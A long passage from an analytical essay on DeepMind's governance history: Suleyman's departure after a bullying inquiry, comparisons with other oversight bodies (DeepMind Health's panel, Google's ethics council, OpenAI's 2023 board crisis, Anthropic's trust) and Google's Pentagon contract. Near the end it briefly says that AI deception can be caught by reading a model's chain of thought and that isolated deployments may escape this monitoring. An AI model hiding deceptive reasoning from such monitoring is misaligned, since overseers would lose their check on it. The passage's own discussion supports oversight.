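It is less clear how many people complained, and about what. Business Insider's investigation, as summarised in Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021), described years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. One former employee said Suleyman used to say "I crush people". According to Fortune (2022), the inquiry covered allegations of harassment as well as bullying. A source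 told CNBC that several complaints had gone to a member of the outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, so some staff may not have trusted the company's managers to deal with them.

A settlement does not prove an allegation, because companies often pay to avoid a dispute. But Suleyman told the Journal that he "drove people too hard" and apologised "unequivocally to those who were affected". A year later he told Greylock, "I really screwed up." He said his expectations had been unreasonable and had created "a very rough environment for some people". He had been working for several years with a coach, who had recently interviewed some of the people who reported to him at DeepMind.

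In that interview he attributed the trouble to "a couple of colleagues" who had complained about his style in 2017 and 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the years of complaints that Business Insider described. The interviewer, Reid Hoffman, did not press him on the difference. Hoffman had been his friend for more than ten years and was announcing that Suleyman would join his investment firm. The investor Eileen Burbidge, who had served on the health panel, also supported Suleyman. She told CNBC that she had always been "a big fan" and still was, and that she was glad the companies had taken the claims seriously and he had apologised.

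### From Google to Microsoft

DeepMind finished transferring the health team in September 2019, while Suleyman was away. On 5 December, Hassabis announced in a post that Suleyman was leaving. He praised Suleyman's work on energy, phone batteries and health care, and said he had "helped set us up for long-term success". The post did not mention the inquiry. Suleyman tweeted that he was moving to Google, where he would join Kent Walker, who oversaw its legal and policy work, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research.

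Tech Brew called Suleyman's new job a promotion because he became a vice president with only two layers of management between him and Pichai. He also got a seat on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. But the companies called the job an "individual contributor role", meaning that he no longer managed staff.

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 for Greylock, Hoffman's firm, shortly before he and Hoffman founded Inflection AI. He came closest of DeepMind's three founders to carrying out the walk-away plan, opening a new laboratory with outside money and Hoffman's backing. Inflection released Pi, a chatbot designed for supportive conversation. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI.

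Suleyman still runs Microsoft AI and still wants outsiders to know more about what AI companies are building. In September 2026 he told Fortune that the leading laboratories should coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). That proposal is much more modest than the global interest company, since every laboratory would keep its owner.

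### Why he left

The complaints are the best-documented reason for his leave. Google and DeepMind said that he stopped managing large teams as a result of the inquiry, and he has apologised for the behaviour that prompted it. Outsiders knew nothing about this in August 2019. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) raised the possibility that his absence signalled a rift between Google and DeepMind over making money from AI. The inquiry explains his leave without that theory, though the theory was reasonable at the time.

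The complaints don't fully explain the timing of Suleyman's leave or his next job. He dated his bad behaviour to 2017 and 2018, but his leave didn't begin until the summer of 2019 (July, according to Business Insider). Employees may have waited before complaining, and the lawyer needed time to investigate. It is also a little odd that he became a vice president of the parent company after an inquiry had found him guilty of misconduct. Large companies often treat founders more gently than other managers, and Google may have preferred to keep him rather than lose him to a competitor.

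Bloomberg's original explanation, the controversy over his projects, fits the timing worse. When he went on leave, the ruling on patient records was two years old, and Google had announced the takeover of the health team nine months earlier. A manager whose projects disappoint might lose his division, but he doesn't usually go on leave for months while a lawyer investigates how he treated people. The setbacks more likely made him easier to do without. The companies might have tried harder to keep him in place if he had still been running a growing health business that Google depended on.

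Suleyman and Hassabis may also have been struggling for control, but there is little direct evidence for it. They were never equal partners, and company filings cited by Shead show that when Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis owned 21 per cent of the shares, Suleyman 5.3 per cent and Shane Legg 4.5 per cent. Hassabis was also strengthening the rest of the management. In his December post, he wrote that DeepMind had spent the past year "formalising a leadership team", and he gave much of the credit for running the company to Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of research. That could mean he was easing Suleyman out, but it could equally have been a normal step for a company that had grown to a thousand people.

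If Mallaby is right that Hassabis recused himself, Hassabis did not formally judge his co-founder, although the people who did would have known that he had to live with the result. The Report's *Friends from the old neighbourhood turn rivals in big tech's AI race* (2024) describes how the two men later competed. But according to Fortune (2025), Suleyman said in 2025 that they were still good friends and in regular touch, and that he had recently texted Hassabis to congratulate him on Google's latest models. This is weak evidence of how they got on in 2019, since people can make up after a bitter quarrel.

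Some people at Google also had reasons to be glad that he was gone. He had promoted the governance plan and, according to Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*, resisted Google's AI work for the US Department of Defense. One source with links to DeepMind told CNBC that some of Google's more technical staff regarded him as an impostor. Judging by the joint statement, Google was involved in the inquiry while it was still negotiating with DeepMind. It could have had a good reason to discipline him and still found the outcome convenient.

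However, Google moved Suleyman closer to Pichai and put him on a council that reviewed its most sensitive projects, which would be a strange way to silence him. Tech Brew contrasted his treatment with that of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of Google's AI ethics team, who lost their jobs after producing research that challenged the company's plans for language models. (Google said that Gebru had resigned.) It would fit the facts better if Google wanted to remove him from the talks but keep him at the company, but no source reports that it did.

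Money may have affected when Suleyman left and where he went. Shead reported that the earn-out from the 2014 sale ended in March 2019, which left early shareholders free to go. Hodson's source, however, believed Alphabet had pushed the founders' payments back by two years. Both could be right if the delay applied only to the founders. In that case, a job at Google might have let Suleyman keep money he would have lost by leaving outright. But this is a guess, and his wish to keep working in AI policy would also explain the choice.

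Suleyman's conduct probably cost him his job at DeepMind, and his weakened position made it easier for the companies to act. The lawyer's report could change this judgement. Serious complaints that reached the companies in 2019 would fully explain why they acted when they did. If the report showed that managers had known about the complaints for two years, the question of timing would be much harder to dismiss.

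### Whether his exit ended the bid

In Mallaby's account, the $15 billion deal collapsed in 2018, at least several months before Suleyman's leave, so his exit did not cause its failure. The talks continued for another twenty months after Bloomberg's report, so his exit did not end them immediately either, though it may have weakened the remaining founders' position.

Suleyman's departure from DeepMind most clearly damaged the remaining founders' fallback plan, which was to walk out. Hoffman, their main known backer, was Suleyman's friend. After December 2019 Suleyman worked for Google, so a walkout would have had to begin without him. Hoffman might still have backed Hassabis and Legg, but when he did fund a new AI laboratory, it was Suleyman's. Google's executives could reasonably have concluded that the threat of a walkout had become weaker.

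The inquiry also gave sceptics at Google an argument against independence, since it had found misconduct by one of the three people who wanted to run the new organisation. They could have asked who would have investigated those complaints if DeepMind had been independent. There is no report that anyone at Google made this argument, and it would have been unfair to Hassabis and Legg, but it is a good question about any company whose founders choose its overseers.

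DeepMind may also have demanded less without Suleyman. If the founders proposed the partial spin-out only after 2019, he was probably no longer there to argue for the more radical plan.

Losing Larry Page probably affected the talks more than losing Suleyman. Alphabet announced that Page was stepping down in the same week that Hassabis announced Suleyman's departure, so the effects of the two events are hard to tell apart. But Pichai had resisted a full separation even while Suleyman was there to argue for it, and Suleyman probably had no arguments left in 2020 that he had not already made in 2017.

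Suleyman himself told Greylock that the founders "made a lot of mistakes" in trying to set up their board, and he has also blamed the collapse of Google's outside ethics council in April 2019 for the plan's failure. He had little reason to add that his own conduct had hurt the plan. But if he was right about the council, Alphabet had already lost enthusiasm for the plan a few months before he went on leave.

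It is not known who led the negotiations for DeepMind after Suleyman left, or whether he tried to help from inside Google. In 2021, Google chose the Advanced Technology Review Council to review DeepMind's work. If Suleyman had already taken his seat on the council by then, he was one of the Google insiders who would oversee DeepMind, although he had argued hardest for outside oversight.

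## Would an independent board have worked?

Suleyman and Hassabis have both since lost faith in the kind of board Suleyman argued for. According to Mallaby, by 2024 and 2025 both men regarded the talks with Google as futile. They thought an independent board would probably have failed in a crisis, and that rules written years in advance would have set the wrong limits. They had also come to believe that bargaining for a structure that doesn't depend on trust damages existing trust. Sergey Brin reportedly objected that outsiders who get such a platform use it for their own ends.

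The founders had reasons to prefer this view. Hassabis still worked for Google and Suleyman had gone to Microsoft, and neither company would have welcomed a board of outsiders with a veto. But the founders had argued the opposite for years and had taken part in the negotiations themselves, so their change of mind deserves to be taken seriously.

The argument about trust is the least convincing. DeepMind's founders revealed their fears by repeatedly asking for legal protection from Google, and Pichai may well have trusted them less for it. But trust between two people is only useful while both keep their jobs, and Page, whom Hassabis trusted, stepped down before the talks were over. The founders had wanted a structure in case someone they didn't trust came to run Google.

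Their argument about rules is stronger, because it is hard to write good rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, for example, originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. In October 2025, before the board had decided, the two companies rewrote the terms. They extended Microsoft's rights to 2032, including rights to models built after AGI, and agreed that independent experts would have to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. DeepMind's licence to Google could easily have been rewritten in the same way.

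However, this is an argument against fixed definitions. One reason to have a board is that its members can decide hard cases when they come up. The objection therefore counts more against the global interest company's charter and licence than against the 3-3-3 board.

Whether such a board would have held up in a crisis depends on how directors, staff and owners behave under pressure. The best evidence comes from bodies that DeepMind, Google and two other AI companies set up.

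### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind tried independent oversight itself in February 2016, when it launched its health division and announced a panel of outsiders to review the division's work with hospitals. Suleyman picked all nine members. According to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), members signed no secrecy agreement and could talk freely to the press. They set their own agenda and elected their own chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any expert they chose without asking permission, and agreed to raise the budget when they spent £59,315. Suleyman wrote in the same report that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading.

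These were unusual freedoms for a company to grant. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, said in comments published by the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same. The panel used these freedoms well. It hired security testers, who found minor weaknesses that DeepMind then dealt with. It also asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with hospitals, and DeepMind put the next two on its website.

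In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. A breast-screening project was about to use Google's cloud, so the panel also asked whether the promise never to connect patients' data to Google's services was "a firm assurance". It advised the division to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its public promises reliable even where the law did not enforce them.

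Dominic King replied for DeepMind the same month. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), he promised work on the business model, user testing and the clarity of the hospital contracts, but did not mention entrenching the separation from Alphabet. DeepMind's founders had been secretly negotiating that question for the whole company, which may explain the omission.

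Google's takeover of the health division five months later also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

The reviewers had correctly identified the main risk to the division's promises, but they could do nothing about it except publish a warning.

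Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken, a panel member who had previously run the British government's digital service, quit in December 2017 and that he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. When Bracken asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the incident. The panel's 2018 report lists Bracken among three members it was replacing, without giving a reason.

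Huppert defended the panel to Hodson as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality to the company. That was a fair point, since a non-executive director owes duties to the company and normally has to keep its secrets, so a panel of directors could hardly have published a warning about Alphabet. Bracken's reform would not have saved the division either, because Alphabet could have dismissed the directors. But Alphabet would probably have had to let the directors vote on the transfer or remove them first, and either step would have made the decision slower and more embarrassing. Reviewers who could only write reports made it much easier for the company to keep its options open.

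The panel is most relevant to how the 3-3-3 board's independent members would have been chosen. Under rules agreed by 2018, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative nominated new reviewers, but Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, made the final decision. He therefore chose who would review his own division while asking Google to accept outsiders it could not control.

The result was better than this arrangement suggests. None of the original nine had worked with Suleyman before, and they criticised his division freely, so outsiders chosen by a founder are not necessarily compliant. Their record also gives little support to Brin's objection. They worked unpaid for the first two years, some made real sacrifices to do so, and their reports covered only hospitals, patients and data. Brin's worry fits the 2015 SpaceX meeting much better, since two of the guests later backed a competitor.

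### Google's advisory council of 2019

Google's own council lasted little more than a week in the spring of 2019 and never met. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a retired diplomat who later ran the CIA. The council was to meet four times that year and give its views on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but it had no power to stop anything.

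The controversy was over another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. They objected to views that an open letter, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not "function as we wanted" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

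Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath and a member of the council, thought its closure was a real loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she wrote that members were going to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. The people she spoke to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. They told her they had looked for people who knew things Google didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and would also listen and change their minds, and she thought Google had found them. She believed everyone would be less safe without the council, including the groups on whose behalf its critics had attacked it.

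Nobody can check that prediction, and Bryson was defending a body she belonged to. But she acknowledged that it was not an ethics board, and that Google had never meant it to have "executive control".

Some of the experts MIT Technology Review consulted thought those limits were the problem. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted such boards to have "real oversight authority", and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said they must be able to say no to projects. Their advice is sound in general, but this council collapsed because Google's staff would not accept one of its members and Google would neither defend nor replace her. If the council had been able to block products, the fight over its membership would probably have been worse.

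According to Suleyman, Alphabet's executives expected the same thing to happen to DeepMind's trustees. Their fear was reasonable, because the founders wanted well-known people, and such people have opponents. Many American conservatives would have seen a board with Barack Obama and Al Gore on it as an arm of the Democratic Party, and adding a conservative might have led DeepMind's employees to revolt. Brin could also have cited the episode as proof that an outside board becomes a platform, although employees had used this board to make their case before its members said anything.

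Legal protection would have made some difference. Google ended its council by adding a paragraph to a web page. A 3-3-3 board with fixed terms and protected seats could have survived two weeks of controversy, and staff who objected to one independent director would have had to persuade the other eight directors or wait for the term to end.

For DeepMind, the more important criticism may be that ethics board members serve only part-time. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the course of research when AI was developing so fast. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that ethics boards are "nobody's day job". The independents on a 3-3-3 board, such as a former president or a disarmament official, would also have come in only for meetings, while the directors from Alphabet and DeepMind worked on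 AI every day.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the formal power that the health panel and Google's council lacked. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, so investors could not vote them out. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, held a minority stake and had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning.

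On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Three of them, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told him a few minutes before they told the public, and gave Microsoft almost no notice.

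The dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned at once. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues a laboratory of their own. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, who apologised, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By 22 November Altman was back, and only D'Angelo, of the four directors, had kept his seat.

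The law did not force the directors to give in. They could have refused to resign and kept control of OpenAI's name, models and contracts. But nearly all the staff would have left to do the same work at Microsoft under Altman, with no nonprofit above them. The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

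It is still disputed whether the directors were right about Altman. Toner said in May 2024 that he had withheld information from them, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had described the company's safety processes inaccurately. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board about 70 pages of messages and documents accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. After a review for the new board, a law firm concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI never published a written report.

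Whatever the merits of the decision, the directors carried it out badly. They showed the staff none of their evidence, had not agreed on a successor who would support them, and gave their main supplier of computers strong reasons to side with Altman. A better-prepared board might have kept enough employees to negotiate. It would still have been in a weak position, because it had formal authority over the company but did not control its employees or its funding.

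This is the best evidence for Hassabis and Suleyman's belief that a board would fail in a crisis. It is also relevant to a 3-3-3 board because OpenAI's board had nine members too at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman and two others left during the year, which made four votes a majority. On a full 3-3-3 board, the three independents and one insider would have needed a fifth vote to dismiss anyone. That would have made both rash and brave decisions less likely, unless some seats were empty.

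### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given outsiders more durable power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of a special class, which entitles it to elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong from early October, reports that ordinary shareholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and that investors with preferred shares elected one. It also reports that the company's certificate of incorporation gives other shareholders no way to override the trust, and that nobody can convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without its consent. DeepMind's founders could have asked for a share like this in 2014.

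Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can also stop some of Anthropic's decisions.

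If all its seats are filled, the trust has a much stronger position than the independents would have had at DeepMind. Its four directors out of seven can win a vote alone. The three independents out of nine would have had to join one of the other sides. When loops wrote, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The three directors it had elected could have voted together against the other three and lost, because Anthropic's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

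The full terms of the agreement that governs the trust are also secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. But outsiders trying to work out who could abolish the trust have much the same problem as those trying to assess DeepMind's Ethics and Safety Review Agreement.

The filing for Anthropic's move to the stock market in November 2026 created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If those votes count towards the supermajority that could change the trust, outside investors can't reach that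 supermajority without the founders. The trust would then be well protected from Wall Street, but it would depend on the goodwill of the people it is meant to oversee.

Still, investors bought the shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google alone bought about $10 billion, and had agreed to offer up to $10 billion more in financing on certain conditions. The company that would not give DeepMind an independent board has put a great deal of money into a laboratory where outsiders choose most of the directors. These decisions are consistent, because Google never owned Anthropic and gave up no control by investing in it. But Anthropic's fundraising shows that outside control need not deter the investment AI requires, which was far from obvious in 2018.

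Anthropic's structure may face a harder test later. The company will probably spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) finds "wiggle room" in how the filing words the company's commitment to humanity. There is no report of the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's management on anything important. As at OpenAI, Anthropic's employees own shares and its suppliers are investors, so a serious dispute could bring the same pressures.

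### What a 3-3-3 board could have done at DeepMind

Much would have depended on whether Hassabis sided with the board. OpenAI's directors lost because they tried to remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. If DeepMind's board had voted to stop Google from releasing a dangerous system and Hassabis had agreed, most of the researchers would probably have supported the decision. Google would then have had to release the system over the objections of the people who understood it best. But a board that voted to stop Hassabis would have been in the same position as OpenAI's directors, and Alphabet could have hired anyone who walked out.

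A 3-3-3 board would therefore have been a better check on Google than on DeepMind's founders. It would have answered the founders' complaint about corporate power, but it would have given the public much less protection against a bad decision that Hassabis and Google both supported. The independents would have been outvoted two to one and could have done little except resign and explain why. To explain, they would have needed the freedom to speak that Huppert's reviewers had, which directors usually lack.

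Money would have been a bigger weakness for an independent board at DeepMind than it was for OpenAI's. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and computers, but Google would also have been paying DeepMind's salaries. But if DeepMind had become a company without shares, its employees would have had no share sale to protect, and so one less reason to side with whoever promised to restore the company's value.

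The founders also set a high standard when they asked whether a board would survive a crisis, because most of a board's work happens in ordinary years. The health panel never won a confrontation, yet it got contracts published and security weaknesses fixed within two years, on a budget smaller than one DeepMind researcher's salary. Directors with votes and a right to see the company's papers could have done more. They might have made Google explain its plans for a system before it was finished, when the plans were still easy to change. A 3-3-3 board could well have failed in a crisis, as Hassabis and Suleyman now expect, and still have been worth having before then.

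## What influence without independence has achieved since 2021

DeepMind's founders had asked Google for a board with outsiders on it. In 2021 they got the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. Hassabis decided to work with Google instead of bargaining against it. He told Mallaby that if he earned its executives' trust, he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

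This strategy is hard to judge from outside, because if Hassabis ever talked Pichai out of something, neither man had much reason to announce it. The best evidence would be a decision on which the two disagreed and Hassabis prevailed. Without one, the strategy has to be judged by the authority he gained and by what happened to the promises he once made conditions of the sale.

### The councils inside Google

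Outsiders know little about the Advanced Technology Review Council. 9to5Google reported in 2019 that a "responsible innovation team" at Google made the initial assessments of AI projects, while senior experts from across Alphabet and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. The Advanced Technology Review Council was probably that council of executives, or grew out of it. If so, Google's own managers ran every stage of the review, including the choice of which DeepMind projects to send to the council. No reporter has described a case in which the council stopped or changed something DeepMind was doing.

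DeepMind also has its own Responsibility and Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work. Shane Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems.

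Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, leads a council that covers the same subject as the Ethics Board of the 2014 agreement. But the Ethics Board was reportedly going to take control of AGI from Google's management. Nothing in DeepMind's description of Legg's council suggests that it has that power, or that any of its members come from outside the company.

The councils may still have more than advisory power over dangerous models. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks, lists capabilities that call for extra precautions, such as seriously helping cyberattackers. Under the February 2025 version, Google would make a model with such a capability generally available only after an internal governance body accepted the case that it was safe. That body could be one of DeepMind's councils or one of Google's. On paper this is a veto over releases, which is more power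 than DeepMind's outside health reviewers ever had. But the people who hold it work for Google, and Google can rewrite the framework.

### Hassabis's larger job

In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and chose Hassabis to run the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis wrote that they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and a simpler way of making decisions. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with speeding up the Gemini models. In October 2024 he moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind.

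The best argument for Hassabis's strategy is that by staying, he came to run both DeepMind and Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the design behind modern language models. Under the global interest company, he and his trustees would have governed only DeepMind, with no say over what Google Brain built. Running both is a real gain if the main danger lies in what the largest companies build.

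But Google now expected Hassabis, in his new job, to catch up with OpenAI, which left him badly placed to argue for delaying a product that was already late. The merger also removed much of the separation that DeepMind had kept since 2014. Hassabis announced a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research, but its job was to set scientific direction, and the five people who were to choose its members all worked for Google: Hassabis, Legg, Jeff Dean, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Zoubin Ghahramani, a research leader from Google Brain.

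Decisions that DeepMind's leaders changed are much harder to find. In July 2021, three months after the talks ended, DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and a large database of predicted protein structures for free. Google could have kept both for itself, but there is no report that anyone there wanted to, and Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs a few months later to make money from the same line of research. The release is good evidence that Google left DeepMind free to do generous things, but it doesn't show that DeepMind changed any decision of Google's.

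In a more promising case, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey voice commands, although its proposal had succeeded in an earlier stage. Google cited a lack of resources, but records Bloomberg reviewed show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So Google's internal process can stop a military project, at least a small one. It is unknown whether DeepMind's leaders played any part in the withdrawal.

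### The end of the promise on weapons

The founders made a ban on military use a condition of the 2014 sale. Google made a similar promise to the public in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract. In February 2025, Google deleted the commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

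Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. He has since told an interviewer that DeepMind needs to work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the benefits of a project must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to accept, since the 2018 principles ruled out certain uses whatever the benefits, while the new ones leave Google to weigh each case.

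The deletion doesn't show that Pichai overruled Hassabis, who may have come to agree with him. If so, the promise would still have been dropped even if Hassabis had all the influence he hoped for. A binding contract would have restrained Hassabis as well as Google. That would have been useful if eleven years inside a large company had made him too ready to see things its way, but a drawback if he was right that the world had changed. His own argument about rules written too early applies here, since nobody drafting terms in 2014 knew about the war in Ukraine.

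DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI Principles, so when Google removed a prohibition from them, the council lost a reason to reject projects. An outside board with its own charter could have kept applying the prohibition.

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The reported text states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it obliges Google to help adjust the model's safety filters on request. Nolan reports that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

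More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter against the deal. Nolan writes that the letter came after the deal was signed, but Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, recalls adding his name the weekend before the deal became public. Google did not reopen the contract, and Turner resigned in June.

### Turner's attempt to use the inside route

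Turner's account of those months is the most detailed description of what happened when someone at DeepMind tried to change a decision from within. He first organised a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed, and then wrote a 25-page proposal. Under it, Google would refuse to let its AI select and attack targets without appropriate human control, or turn bulk data into profiles of people not under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees, reporting to the chief scientist, would examine defence contracts. Its role would be only advisory, but if management overrode it, Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report.

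This was a far smaller request than the 3-3-3 board. It involved no outside directors or transfer of ownership, and Pichai could still have signed whatever he wanted. Turner sent the request to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. They passed him to members of their teams, who told him to expect an answer in months. The press reported the signed contract less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

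Turner concludes that a seat at the table doesn't work. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but thinks the final terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. He also warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations. His evidence about the result is strong, because the reported contract contains no binding limit of the kind he wanted. His evidence that Hassabis lacked influence is weaker. Hassabis may have argued against the terms and lost, but he may instead have thought them acceptable, which would mean that he no longer wanted what DeepMind's founders had demanded in 2014.

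Turner also raised a safety question of the kind Hassabis had expected to help decide. Researchers can catch some deception by an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner believes the Pentagon will run Gemini on isolated machines, where Google's staff can't see that reasoning and perhaps nobody with the right training will. He is partly guessing about the set-up, though the military does keep its classified networks separate from commercial ones. If he is right, the contract weakens one of the main checks DeepMind's safety researchers rely on.

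An independent DeepMind might not have refused. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Independence from a large parent made Anthropic's refusal possible, but it didn't lead OpenAI to refuse. If DeepMind had become a global interest company, Google could still have used its licence to supply the Pentagon even if DeepMind's trustees objected, unless the licence excluded military work.

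In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff launched a bid for union recognition, the first formal one at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks the two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would represent. British law can force an employer to recognise a union that has enough support, but compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays. The staff would still need Google's agreement to negotiate about weapons.

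### The change of leadership in August 2026

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day on 5 August 2026, writing that he wanted to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability". *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) describes his new role as advising on models and research. He kept Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu, who had spent thirteen years at DeepMind, replaced him as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and took over Gemini 4, which Google has since released.

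*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Nolan also reports that engineers feared the "longstanding firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

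Where the managers work is a poor measure of who has power. As chief executive, Hassabis already answered to Pichai, so the new reporting line changes little in itself. The loss of the title matters more, because a chief executive can speak for an organisation in a way that one senior vice president among many usually can't. It is also unclear how much power Hassabis has as chairman. A company's chairman normally leads a voting board, but Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and no report describes any decision that its chairman can make or block.

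The reshuffle seems to have had commercial causes. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, rivals were ahead at writing software, and prominent researchers had left, including Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis. Some employees found Hassabis less present than Sergey Brin, who had come back to work on AI. The spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

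If commercial trouble did cost Hassabis his job, it exposed a weakness in his strategy. He had told Mallaby that people at Google would come to trust him as they succeeded together. Influence based on that trust is likely to shrink when the successes stop, and a company that has fallen behind is also most tempted to cut corners on safety. An independent director with a fixed term would have kept his seat even if a model was late.

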